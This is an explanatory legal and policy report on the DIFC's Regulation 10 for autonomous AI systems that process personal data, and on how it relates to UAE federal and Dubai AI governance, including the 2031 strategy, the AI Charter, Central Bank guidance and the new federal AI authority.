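# DIFC Regulation 10 and the UAE's national AI governance

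## What is Regulation 10, and what legal authority stands behind it?

Regulation 10 is a binding rule on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that process personal data. It applies in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone in Dubai with its own civil and commercial laws, regulators and courts. The rule is the last chapter of the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), which add detail to a general data protection law. According to Gokulan's *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*, the DIFC proposed the rule in April 2023 and consulted the public for 30 days. It took effect on 1 September 2023. In *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023), the law firm Clyde & Co counted it among the first legislative provisions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to mention AI.

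### The federation, Dubai and the DIFC

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, including Dubai. The federal government legislates for the whole country, and each emirate's ruler legislates locally. The DIFC is in Dubai but is exempt from much of the law that applies in the rest of the emirate.

The DIFC can make its own civil and commercial law because of a federal statute, *Federal Law No. 8 of 2004*. The UAE Ministry of Justice's text of the statute allows the federation to create a financial free zone by decree, with its own legal personality and borders set by the federal Cabinet. Under Article 3, federal laws apply in such a zone "with the exception of the civil and commercial federal laws". The same article specifies that the federal law against money laundering still applies, and the *Cabinet Resolution of 2007 Regarding the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2007) adds the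 laws against terrorism. Article 8 of a DIFC law of 2004, in the version that the DIFC (2024) publishes, uses the federal exemption to allow DIFC law to apply "notwithstanding any Federal Law on civil or commercial matters".

Federal criminal law therefore applies in the zone. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* notes that a privacy breach in the DIFC can be a crime in some circumstances, which the Dubai police would investigate and could refer to the public prosecutor.

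Data protection is different because the federal statute, the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data*, excludes free zones that have data protection laws of their own, as both Al Tamimi & Company, in *UAE's new federal data protection law*, and DataGuidance, in *United Arab Emirates*, explain. Lawyers therefore don't need to settle whether data protection counts as civil or commercial law. The statute has been in effect since January 2022 and governs data protection onshore, meaning in the parts of the UAE outside the financial free zones. According to DataGuidance, the federal government had not published the law's executive regulations as of March 2025, and companies have until six months after publication to comply. By March 2025, a DIFC firm running an AI system on customer data had been under specific duties for a year and a half, while the compliance period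 for onshore firms had not begun.

The DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022) likewise treats the rest of the UAE as separate, defining a "third country" as any jurisdiction other than the DIFC, "whether in the UAE or elsewhere". A firm that sends client records from the DIFC to an office across the road in onshore Dubai is therefore exporting data. The 2023 regulations list the places whose data protection the DIFC accepts as adequate, including California and Abu Dhabi Global Market, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, but not the onshore UAE.

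### Who makes the rules and who administers them

The Ruler of Dubai enacts DIFC laws. Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum signed the DIFC's *Enactment Notice* (2020) for the Data Protection Law on 21 May 2020. Article 53 of that law gives the power to make regulations, which rank below laws, to the board of directors of the DIFC Authority, the body that runs the zone. The board makes them after consulting the Commissioner of Data Protection, who may also propose them. The Commissioner normally publishes a draft for public comment, which lasts at least 30 days unless the board sets another period.

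Regulations made in this way are "binding in nature", while guidance is "indicative and non-binding". This matters for Regulation 10 because its official text has twelve footnotes headed "guidance", some of which go further than the clauses they explain.

The Commissioner administers both the law and the regulations. The President of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner for up to five years at a time. The Commissioner can inspect firms, demand documents, order a firm to stop processing data, impose fines and bring cases before the DIFC Courts. The law requires the Commissioner to act independently and take instructions from nobody, but the Commissioner apparently also works for the DIFC Authority, whose board makes the rules. The DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection* page names Jacques Visser as Commissioner, and Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection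 Regulations* (2026) lists him as the authority's Chief Legal Officer, receiving comments on proposed amendments to Regulation 10.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) is a separate body that authorises and supervises financial firms in the zone. It does not administer the Data Protection Law. A bank in the DIFC answers to the DFSA for its banking and to the Commissioner for the personal data its AI systems use, while a software company there may answer only to the Commissioner.

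The Data Protection Law covers companies incorporated in the DIFC wherever they process data, and outside companies that process data in the DIFC under stable arrangements. *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* (Bird & Bird, 2025) reports that amendments in force since 15 July 2025 extended the law to all processing within the DIFC. Regulation 10 applies to the same parties as the law.

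### Systems, Deployers, Operators and Providers

Regulation 10 defines a System as a machine-based system that works autonomously or semi-autonomously, processes personal data and generates output from it. Humans, the System or both may set the purposes of the processing. The guidance excludes software that humans control deterministically, since other parts of the law already cover ordinary automated processing. The definition includes a chatbot that reads a customer's messages and composes replies, but not a payroll script.

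One footnote broadens the scope considerably. If a System looks or behaves like an identifiable living person, running it counts as processing that person's data, even if the System handles no other personal data and nobody intended the resemblance. Avatars and cloned voices are the obvious examples.

Responsibility falls mainly on the Deployer. Ordinary data protection law assigns responsibility to a "controller", the person who determines why and how somebody's data is processed. A sufficiently autonomous system might have no such person, so Regulation 10 ties responsibility to authority and benefit instead. A Deployer is anyone under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs, or who receives the benefit of its output. This applies regardless of who hosts the System or who chose its purposes. The law then treats the Deployer as the controller. The guidance compares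 the System to an employee, whose employer is liable for what the employee does.

This definition is very wide. Read literally, it covers a company that merely buys a report that someone else's AI system wrote about named individuals. The text sets no minimum level of benefit.

A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to others. An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises the System for a Deployer, and it has the duties of a "processor", someone who handles data on a controller's behalf. A vendor that sells a System but does not run or supervise it remains a Provider and owes users no notice. It is still subject to the prohibitions described below, which apply to any "person" who provides or offers a System for commercial use. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, simplifies the distinction by calling any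 third-party vendor an Operator, which is broader than the Regulation's definition.

### Notices, evidence and the register

Deployers and Operators must follow the general principles of the Data Protection Law whenever a System uses personal data or is trained on it. Those principles include a lawful basis, specified purposes, no more data than necessary, accuracy and security. Regulation 10 adds duties for anyone who uses a System in an application or website.

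Users must receive a clear notice when they first use the System. It has to alert them to any processing that humans do not initiate or direct, and to the effect on their legal rights. It must also describe:

- the purposes that humans have set, and the principles and limits within which the System can set further ones
- the output and how the firm uses it
- the principles behind the design, with any built-in safeguards
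- the codes or certifications that the developers followed, which may include several outside standards that the regulation names.

Other information is due only on request. An affected party can ask for evidence that the System meets any audit and certification requirements the Commissioner has set. The firm must also be able to show that the System contains an algorithm that makes it seek human intervention in three situations: when its processing may have an unfair or discriminatory impact, when public authorities need access to personal data in a criminal matter, and when it may breach the separate rules on marketing messages and cookies. A risk and impact assessment goes with each. These disclosure duties are also design requirements in effect, because a firm must build the mechanism before it can provide evidence of it.

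Finally, the firm must supply a register on request. The register lists the System's uses and why they are necessary and proportionate, how individuals can access their data, and whether the System makes decisions alone. It also lists who else receives the data, on what legal basis, and where those recipients are.

The right to ask belongs sometimes to an "affected party" and sometimes to a "relevant party". The regulations define neither term, and Regulation 10 sets no deadline for a reply. A firm may redact or summarise its evidence to protect intellectual property, but only as far as necessary. The Commissioner can demand the full version and order changes to the redactions.

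### Design concepts and limits on purpose

Any System that may affect an individual, positively or negatively, must follow five design concepts: ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. Transparency is the most concrete, as the firm must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms, with supporting evidence. Security means keeping data confidential and preventing breaches, and accountability means having internal controls or outside audits. The ethical concept is the most poorly drafted. Under it, algorithmic decisions and their data "should be unbiased and mitigated", but it doesn't specify what the firm should mitigate. The 2026 proposals would add safety to the list.

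Regulation 10.3.2 contains a rule that ordinary data protection law lacks. Nobody may use or offer a System commercially to process personal data unless humans have set or approved its purposes, or the System sets them solely from human-defined principles and within human-defined constraints. For example, an AI agent may decide to look up a customer's payment history to resolve a complaint, provided that its owners set the limits on such decisions. According to a footnote in the guidance, these limits must be exhaustive and "hard coded", so that the System cannot change them. This requirement suits conventional software better than a language model, whose behaviour depends largely on training and instructions. A firm that uses a language model can meet the binding clause more easily than the footnote, because the clause requires only that the constraints exist and hold.

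### Complaints and penalties

An individual can complain to the Commissioner about the outcome of a System's processing, so they can challenge the decision itself as well as how the firm handled their data. The Commissioner may investigate, mediate or order the firm to act. According to the DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most investigations close within six months, and either side can appeal to the DIFC Courts within 30 days of a finding. The 2022 text already allowed individuals to ask the courts for compensation, and Bird & Bird report that the 2025 amendments introduced a private right of action.

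A breach of the regulations is a breach of the law, which provides for two kinds of fine. A schedule sets maximum fines for breaches of particular articles. In the 2022 text, these ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. Regulation 10 had no entry in the schedule, but a Deployer that broke the general principles could be fined up to $50,000. The Commissioner may also impose a general fine, with no upper limit, in proportion to the seriousness of the breach and the risk of harm. A false statement about certification can lead to enforcement as a deceptive practice.

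### High-risk commercial use

The strictest part of the rule is Regulation 10.3.3. It prohibits commercial use of a System for certain high-risk processing unless four conditions hold:

1. The Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for Systems in high-risk use.
2. The System complies with all of them.
3. The System processes personal data solely for purposes that humans have defined or approved.
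4. The Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO), with much the same competencies, status and tasks as a data protection officer.

The official text joins these four conditions with "and", so a firm must meet all of them. The plain-text copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, also uses "and" (*DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*, 2023). The summary in *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, mistakenly omits the second condition and puts "or" before the last, so a reader might think appointing an officer is enough. The third condition is stricter than the general rule because a System in high-risk use may not set its own purposes, even within limits set by humans.

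The Data Protection Law defines four kinds of high-risk processing, but Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to the one in sub-clause (a). This covers the adoption of new or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise. The other three kinds do not trigger Regulation 10.3.3 by themselves. They are processing large volumes of data that are likely to bring high risk, extensive automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, and processing material amounts of sensitive data such as health records. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants automatically is doing high-risk processing because of the profiling, but it needs an ASO under Regulation 10.3.3 only if its method is also new or different and raises the risk.

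The guidance is less precise, referring to "any High Risk Processing Activities", and Waystone likewise describes the extra duties as applying to high-risk processing in general. The clause is binding and the footnote is not, so the narrower reading is legally stronger. The two readings may differ little in practice, because a firm introducing AI will often struggle to argue that the technology is not new. A cautious firm would probably appoint the officer anyway.

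### Certification and enforcement so far

When the regulation took effect in September 2023, the Commissioner had not set any certification requirements, so no one could meet the first of the four conditions. The high-risk uses in the clause were therefore unlawful. The guidance confirms that the drafters intended this.

These arrangements took time to develop, and in July 2024 the DIFC still described them as work in progress. Its account in the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) credits an advisory committee of outside experts with developing a certification process and a "job description" for the officer. Waystone's guide, which predates 2026, reports that the DIFC had published a certification framework under which approved bodies would grant the certificates. The database GCC LexAI, in *DIFC Regulation 10*, has a machine-generated summary of a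 DIFC document called the "Accreditation and Certification Framework for Autonomous Systems", with criteria for the certifying bodies and audit criteria for the Systems. By November 2025 at least one such body was operating. Pinsent Masons, in *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), described White Label Consultancy as "currently the only external" body with DIFC approval.

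In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected the certification requirements to come in guidance that year, which seems to contradict the other accounts. But those accounts are more specific, and an approved certifier would need requirements to certify against. Most likely the framework exists and the DIFC has more detail to add. In a June 2026 press release, carried by Mid-East.Info as *DIFC announces consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), the DIFC promises "greater clarity on certification requirements" rather than a first set of them, which fits that reading. If so, a condition that firms can meet has replaced the outright ban, though for several months they had very few places to get a certificate.

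Another difficulty is that Article 50 of the parent law makes participation in a certification scheme voluntary, while Regulation 10.3.3 makes certification a condition of doing business. The two may be compatible, because Article 50 concerns schemes for firms and Regulation 10 concerns Systems. No recorded court ruling addresses the question.

Noqta's *DIFC Regulation 10 AI compliance Dubai 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline and calls enforcement "now live". Other vendors repeat the date, but it does not appear in Regulation 10, which has bound firms since September 2023 and has no grace period. Waystone is less specific, saying that the DIFC had "clarified" that it planned to start enforcing early in 2026. The Commissioner seems to have held back from enforcing the regulation for the first two years and then given firms a date to prepare for. A regulator can do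 that without changing the law, and individuals could complain before that date.

No penalty or decision under Regulation 10 is on public record. The DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* page lists two decision notices, both from 2022, before the rule existed. It also reports 146 fines in 2021, all for failing to file or renew a notification with the Commissioner, and 41 in 2022, 38 of them for the same failures. The page is weak evidence about later years, because its statistics stop in mid-2023, even in a copy from February 2026. The Commissioner also has no duty to publish each fine. Under the standard notice, the Commissioner "may" publish the details if the firm does not object to the penalty, so a fine under Regulation 10 could have been issued without being made public.

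## What do the national strategy, the AI minister and the AI Charter do, and whom do they bind?

Regulation 10 imposes duties on firms, and the Commissioner can fine those that break them. Most federal AI policy does not impose such duties. The National AI Strategy 2031 is a plan for the government's own work, which the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence coordinates. The AI Charter is a short statement of principles. None of the three imposes new legal duties on private companies, in the DIFC or onshore.

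### The 2017 launch and the 2031 strategy

The strategy came in two stages. In October 2017, according to the UAE government (2024), the UAE launched a "Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" with five themes. Its aims included better government performance and first place in AI investment. The UAE government's fuller document, *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, came later. It is undated, but it refers to the summer of 2018 as past and the 2019 World Government Summit as upcoming, so officials probably finished it around the end of 2018. Official accounts sometimes merge the two stages. For example, the Government of Dubai Media Office's April 2026 announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives 2017 as the launch date of the 2031 strategy.

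The document has eight objectives:

1. build a reputation as a destination for AI
2. make priority sectors more competitive through AI
3. develop a "fertile ecosystem" for AI companies
4. use AI in government services
5. attract and train workers
6. bring leading researchers to work with industry
7. provide the data and infrastructure for testing AI
8. ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

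Most of the national strategy concerns economic growth. Its headline figure is up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra output, assuming every industry automates as far as existing technology allows. The priority sectors are energy, transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. Finance, the DIFC's main business, is not one of them, although the strategy lists it among the industries with the most to gain.

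### What the eighth objective promised

The eighth objective assigns its domestic work to the existing UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which has members from every emirate. Digital Watch's *UAE forms Council to oversee AI integration in public sector* reports that the Cabinet had created the Council, chaired by the AI minister, to find uses for AI in government and education. The strategy also gives the Council a "national governance review" covering data management, ethics, cybersecurity, foreign legislation and the global risks of AI. The Council oversees the whole strategy too, so it both promotes AI in government and reviews its risks.

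The remaining promises are international. The UAE hosted more than 100 experts at a Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence Roundtable in February 2018. The minister's office was to organise a second one for 2019, with partners including UNESCO and the OECD. It also hoped to turn the roundtable into an intergovernmental panel on AI, similar to the UN's climate panel. President Macron of France had proposed such an AI panel in March 2018. The panel would help provide a framework for future regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner".

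Objective 8 contains no draft law, creates no regulator and sets no date for legislation. On personal data, the strategy describes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as an opportunity to reconsider how companies handle consumer data, and leaves the details to a consultative group. It also proposes a certificate for safe and verified AI, the "UAI Seal of Approval", as part of a branding campaign to attract business. A company could still sell its product without the seal, whereas Regulation 10 makes certification a condition of certain high-risk uses.

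Some of this has since happened. The UAE Cabinet's profile of the minister, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, lists the federal data protection law among his initiatives, and the Charter followed in 2024. The profile does not mention a completed governance review or an intergovernmental panel. The data protection law is only partly in place, because the government had not issued the law's executive regulations by mid-2026.

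### The minister's office and its powers

Omar Al Olama became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017, when the UAE created the post. The UAE Cabinet's profile describes the post as the first of its kind in the world. In July 2020 his title became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. Al Olama is the only person to have held the post.

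Official descriptions of the AI minister's job concern promotion and coordination. The UAE government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025) lists investing in AI to improve government performance, raising the digital economy's share of national output, and making the UAE a reference point for remote work. Under the 2031 strategy, the minister's office also brokers partnerships, helps other ministries use AI, and trains officials.

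The office can also draft policy. In 2024 it worked with the foreign ministry on the country's position on international AI policy, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024). The position became official only when the Cabinet approved it.

None of these sources mentions a power for the AI minister to license AI developers, inspect companies or impose fines, and none cites a law that defines the post. Regulators of particular sectors and zones hold those powers. If a bank's AI system mistreats a customer, the bank may have to answer to the Central Bank onshore, or to the DFSA and the Commissioner in the DIFC, but apparently not to the AI minister.

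Al Olama's other positions probably give the minister more influence than the title alone suggests. Al Olama has also been Director General of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023, and the Cabinet profile lists several posts in Dubai, including chair of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. These positions give Al Olama access to federal and Dubai policymakers, but none includes authority over the Commissioner.

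### The AI Charter

In July 2024 the federal government published the *UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is a few pages long. The Charter describes itself as a "guiding framework" to protect the rights of people in the UAE when others develop or use AI, and it aligns itself with the national strategy.

The AI Charter has no sanctions, enforcement body, complaints procedure or definition of AI, and it does not specify which companies or agencies should follow it. Most of its principles describe what the country aims for or values. On safety, for example, the UAE "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". In the DIFC, by contrast, the Commissioner can order a firm to stop processing personal data. The UAE government's page on the Charter, dated June 2026, adds policy objectives and expected outcomes, including more investment and a better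 position in global rankings, but no means of enforcement.

The Charter's twelfth principle comes closest to a legal duty, since it stresses compliance with international treaties and local laws, but those laws already bind people. A DIFC company would have to obey Regulation 10 even if the Charter did not exist.

The DIFC cannot have written Regulation 10 to implement the Charter, because the regulation took effect ten months earlier. Nor does the Charter mention the DIFC. The two texts still cover some of the same ground:

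| Charter principle | Closest counterpart in Regulation 10 |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-machine ties: AI should put human well-being first | None |
| 2. Safety: systems should meet the highest standards | Partial: Systems must be secure, which mainly concerns data. The 2026 proposals would add safety |
| 3. Algorithmic bias: AI should be fair and inclusive | Systems must be fair and their decisions unbiased. They must seek human intervention if their processing may discriminate |
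| 4. Data privacy: privacy is a "top priority" | The general principles of the Data Protection Law apply, including a lawful basis and no more data than necessary |
| 5. Transparency: people should understand how AI makes decisions | Users receive a notice at first use, and firms must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms |
| 6. Human oversight: human judgment should correct errors and biases | Humans must set or approve a System's purposes, or the limits within which it sets them |
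| 7. Governance and accountability | The Deployer is responsible as controller. Firms need internal controls or outside audits, and an ASO for certain high-risk uses |
| 8. Technological excellence: AI should drive innovation | None |
| 9. Human commitment: AI should serve the public good and protect fundamental rights | No general counterpart, though individuals can complain about a System's output |
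| 10. Peaceful coexistence with AI | None |
| 11. AI awareness and equal access to its benefits | None |
| 12. Compliance with treaties and laws | Regulation 10 is one of those laws |

The principles without a counterpart are mostly national ambitions that would be hard to turn into duties for a single firm. For example, a regulator would find it much harder to check whether a bank upholds peaceful coexistence with AI than whether it gave its customers a notice.

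Even where the Charter and Regulation 10 address the same subject, their scope can differ. The Charter's principle on human oversight covers any error an AI system makes. The mechanism in Regulation 10 calls for human intervention in only three situations, so a mistake that is neither unfair nor discriminatory might not trigger it. Unlike Regulation 10, the Charter also covers AI that uses no personal data, such as a system that controls a desalination plant.

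### The Central Bank's guidance for financial firms

In February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) issued a guidance note with more detailed expectations for the firms it licenses, covering consumer protection and the responsible use of AI and machine learning. The bank announced the note on 23 February (CBUAE, 2026), although Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* dates its publication to 11 February.

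The note is more specific than the Charter and, on some points, than Regulation 10. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026), the note centres on "high-impact decisions", which materially affect a customer's access to financial products or services, such as approving a loan or settling an insurance claim. Firms should test their systems for bias at least once a year and after any major change to a model. Boards and senior managers are accountable for the results, even when an outside supplier runs the system.

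Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a human review. Pinsent Masons add that firms should provide disclosures in both Arabic and English. Under the note, fully autonomous systems are acceptable only for low-risk processes, so a bank that let software reject mortgage applications without any way for a human to intervene would probably not meet this standard.

Both law firms describe the guidance as non-binding, but it carries some force because the Central Bank supervises the firms that receive it. Hadef & Partners expect it to come up in supervisory reviews. The guidance also supplements existing rules on consumer protection and outsourcing. In it, the Central Bank expects firms to comply with the federal data protection law, even though that law's executive regulations do not yet exist.

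The Central Bank has binding rules that can affect AI indirectly. Its new regulation on operational risk, described in Rasheed's *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*, took effect on 14 September 2026. It requires firms to manage IT risks, including those from system changes, and to commission outside penetration tests of critical functions. An AI system that a bank depends on would presumably fall under these requirements like any other software.

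The guidance applies to institutions that the Central Bank licenses, while the DFSA supervises financial firms in the DIFC. A banking group that operates both onshore and in the DIFC therefore has two sets of AI standards to follow. It could in theory disregard the detailed onshore guidance, but it must comply with the DIFC regulation, whose wording is often vaguer.

### The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data

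On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister and Ruler of Dubai, announced a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Some official texts call it the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Al Olama chairs it, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it takes over the functions of three bodies:

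- the minister's AI office
- the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA)
- the UAE Data Office, which the government created in 2021 to oversee data protection.

The new Authority will lead the national AI strategy, manage government data and propose legislation. It will also set standards for data and AI and ensure compliance "across federal entities", which means ministries and federal agencies. The announcement mentions no power over private companies. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* treats the Authority's rulemaking, supervisory and enforcement powers as open questions.

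Its legal basis is also unclear, because the announcement names no founding law. The *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) created the Data Office. Replacing that office would normally require another decree-law, which might also define the new body's powers.

The most practical question for onshore companies is who will enforce the federal data protection law. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the Data Office as the supervisory authority, able to investigate complaints, audit companies and impose fines. But Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the office never became fully operational and that enforcement has "remained elusive", so Chambers seems to be describing the office's legal powers rather than actual enforcement.

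If the new Authority has inherited all of the Data Office's functions, it has probably inherited enforcement too. Morgan Lewis reports that the market expects both this and the missing executive regulations, but the government has confirmed neither. The Authority also has a lot of digital government work, which could delay data protection further.

The announcement does not extend the Authority's jurisdiction to the DIFC, which is not a federal entity. Morgan Lewis notes that the DIFC's Commissioner operates independently of the federal data protection law, and suggests that the new Authority could learn from the Commissioner's enforcement practice. But the Authority's mandate includes aligning federal and local digital projects, which might lead to cooperation with Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed could encourage this, since he both chairs the federal Cabinet and enacts the DIFC's laws.

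A new federal decree-law may matter more for Regulation 10. It allows firms in the financial free zones to serve mainland customers, according to *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* (Jain, 2026). DIFC data protection law applies to companies incorporated in the DIFC wherever they process data. Unless the decree-law changes this, more people on the mainland could be subject to decisions made by AI systems that Regulation 10 covers.

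### AI agents in government and the prospect of a federal AI law

In April 2026 the federal government set a two-year target for moving half of its services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions without human intervention. It plans to train 80,000 employees and judge ministers partly on how fast they adapt. In November the Cabinet told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira, an AI assistant that will open to the public in March 2027, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*.

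The UAE appears to have no general federal AI statute as of December 2026. Al Tamimi & Company found none in the summer and instead listed the laws that apply to AI, including those on cybercrime, civil liability and personal data. On 1 October, *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* ("The UAE writes the law of the future", 2026), a column in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, still described AI legislation as an opportunity for the country. At its November meeting, the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a new section on AI procurement in the government's financial policies, but announced no general AI law.

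The UAE is closer to a binding federal law on AI in one sector, healthcare. In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of that law, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It would cover the development, licensing and use of AI-powered health systems, as well as legal liability and patients' rights. The announcement does not identify the body that would issue the licences.

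## How does Regulation 10 connect to Dubai's AI policy and to outside standards?

Dubai has AI policies separate from the federal ones. They are mostly advisory or govern the emirate's public bodies, so they place few duties on private firms. Regulation 10 names one of Dubai's digital agencies, along with several federal and international bodies, in a clause on what a firm must tell its users.

### Dubai's own AI policy

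The Ethical AI Toolkit is the oldest of these policies. Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital government office, launched it in January 2019, and the Dubai Digital Authority has since taken over the toolkit. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* describes principles and guidelines, with a self-assessment tool for developers, intended for industry, academia and individuals. At the launch, Smart Dubai (2019) argued that organisations needed advice on AI, and that regulators still had to learn how to oversee the technology without stifling innovation.

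The people who build or run an AI system use the tool to rate their performance against each guideline and answer questions about their safeguards. A results page shows where they fall short of the suggested level. Nobody checks the answers, and Digital Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* has a disclaimer that makes users responsible for all consequences of using it. The federal government offers a similar tool for the whole country. According to the UAE AI Office's *What is the self-assessment tool for?*, its results will not be audited for now.

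Some public bodies have made the toolkit compulsory for themselves. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority was the first, according to Smart Dubai's *AI Self-Assessment Tool Has Been Used on 18 AI Use Cases*. It applied the tool to 15 projects and found ethical gaps that its staff had missed. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority DEWA Adopts Smart Dubai’s Ethical AI Toolkit* says the utility set a minimum score and looks more closely at any project that falls below it. Early use was narrow, since the transport authority's projects seem to account for 15 of the 18 cases in Smart Dubai's title. ITU's *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates* reports 17,178 visits in the first year, but these were visits to web pages, not uses of the tool.

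Later policies concentrate on government. In April 2024 Dubai's Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI, an annual plan to speed up the use of AI across the emirate. One of its first measures was to appoint a chief AI officer in each government body. An AI Policy for Government Entities, which covers all Dubai government departments, followed in 2025. According to the news outlet OGN (2025), it is based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and "proactive regulation".

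The Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the emirate's cybersecurity agency, has also issued an AI Security Policy. Dubai Culture's *ISO 42001 AI policy* commits the emirate's culture authority to following the Centre's policy, the AI ethics guidelines and the UAE's AI strategy. A public body can therefore adopt voluntary guidelines as rules for its own staff. A private company in Dubai doesn't have to follow them unless it agrees to, for example in a contract to supply a government department.

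### The DIFC's "AI-native" plan

On 21 April 2026 the DIFC announced that it would become the world's first "AI-native" financial centre. This means building AI into its laws, business services, training and physical district, rather than adding it to existing operations. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to become the world’s first AI Native financial centre* forecasts $3.5 billion in economic benefits and 25,000 jobs. By 2030 a substantial share of the district should have intelligent buildings, self-driving transport and service robots.

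The plan covers the DIFC Authority's own work and the development of the zone. It imposes no duties on firms, but it does promise new ethics and governance frameworks for people, AI agents and robots. The announcement presents Regulation 10 as part of the foundation for this, along with a five-year AI strategy that the DIFC adopted in 2023. It also mentions "aligning with Dubai's AI strategy" and with national ambitions, but doesn't explain what alignment would require. It describes having less inherited regulation than older financial centres as an advantage, which is in some tension with the ambition to set a global benchmark for AI governance.

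Demand for clear rules is probably growing. In a June 2025 DFSA survey of 661 firms, 52% used AI, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Middle East AI News' *DIFC set to become the world’s first AI-native financial centre*. Arif Amiri, the DIFC Authority's chief executive, told Al Bayan in October 2026 that companies needed clarity about who is responsible for AI, and that laws had to keep up as agents and robots spread.

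### The codes that a notice must describe

Clause 10.2.2(b)(v) of Regulation 10 connects the rule to other bodies' standards. The notice that people receive when they first use a System must describe the codes, certifications or principles behind its design. In the text that AGORA reproduces, these "may include" documents from:

- the Dubai Digital Authority, which is responsible for the toolkit
- the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that adopted AI principles in 2019
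- UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021
- the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks
- four UAE financial regulators, which jointly issued guidelines for financial institutions that adopt "enabling technologies".

Two of those four regulators, the Central Bank and the Securities and Commodities Authority, are federal. The others are the DFSA and its counterpart in Abu Dhabi Global Market. Their joint guidelines are the only document on the list that federal bodies helped write. The list does not include the National AI Strategy 2031 or the AI Charter, which did not yet exist. The Commissioner may designate further codes from national or international bodies, so adding the Charter would probably not require amending the regulation.

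The clause makes none of these codes compulsory. A firm can follow one, several or something else, but it cannot misdescribe its choice, because the notice must be "comprehensive, true and plain". If a recruitment company in the DIFC tells applicants that its CV-screening system follows the Dubai Digital Authority's principles, but its developers have never read them, that false claim breaches Regulation 10, even though the company was free to ignore the toolkit.

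The Commissioner could demand information to test the claim, order the company to correct the notice and impose a fine. An applicant might also use the private right of action, which is for people whose data a firm has processed in breach of the Data Protection Law, according to Zawya's *DIFC Announces Enactment of Amendments to Select DIFC Legislation* (2025). The applicant would presumably have to show that the false notice made the processing unlawful, a question no recorded judgment has considered.

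The clause is likely to matter most when a firm makes a specific claim, such as that it holds a particular certificate, which anyone can check. A vague claim would be much harder to challenge, because it is difficult to prove that a system does not reflect the OECD's broad principles. Choosing an undemanding code does not lower the legal minimum, because the five design concepts in Regulation 10 apply whichever code the notice describes.

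### "Plug and play" and the advisory committee

The DIFC promotes this freedom of choice as a strength. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024* (2024), an entry for an innovation prize, describes Regulation 10 as a "plug and play" environment. It says developers can build generative AI on any template principles or frameworks, "within reason" and after consultation if the Commissioner asks for it. The clause itself contains neither condition. The DIFC used the phrase "plug and play" again in December 2025, in Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Solidifies Dubai’s Position as a Global Hub for Digital Economy*, this time describing firms as applying "best fit" principles.

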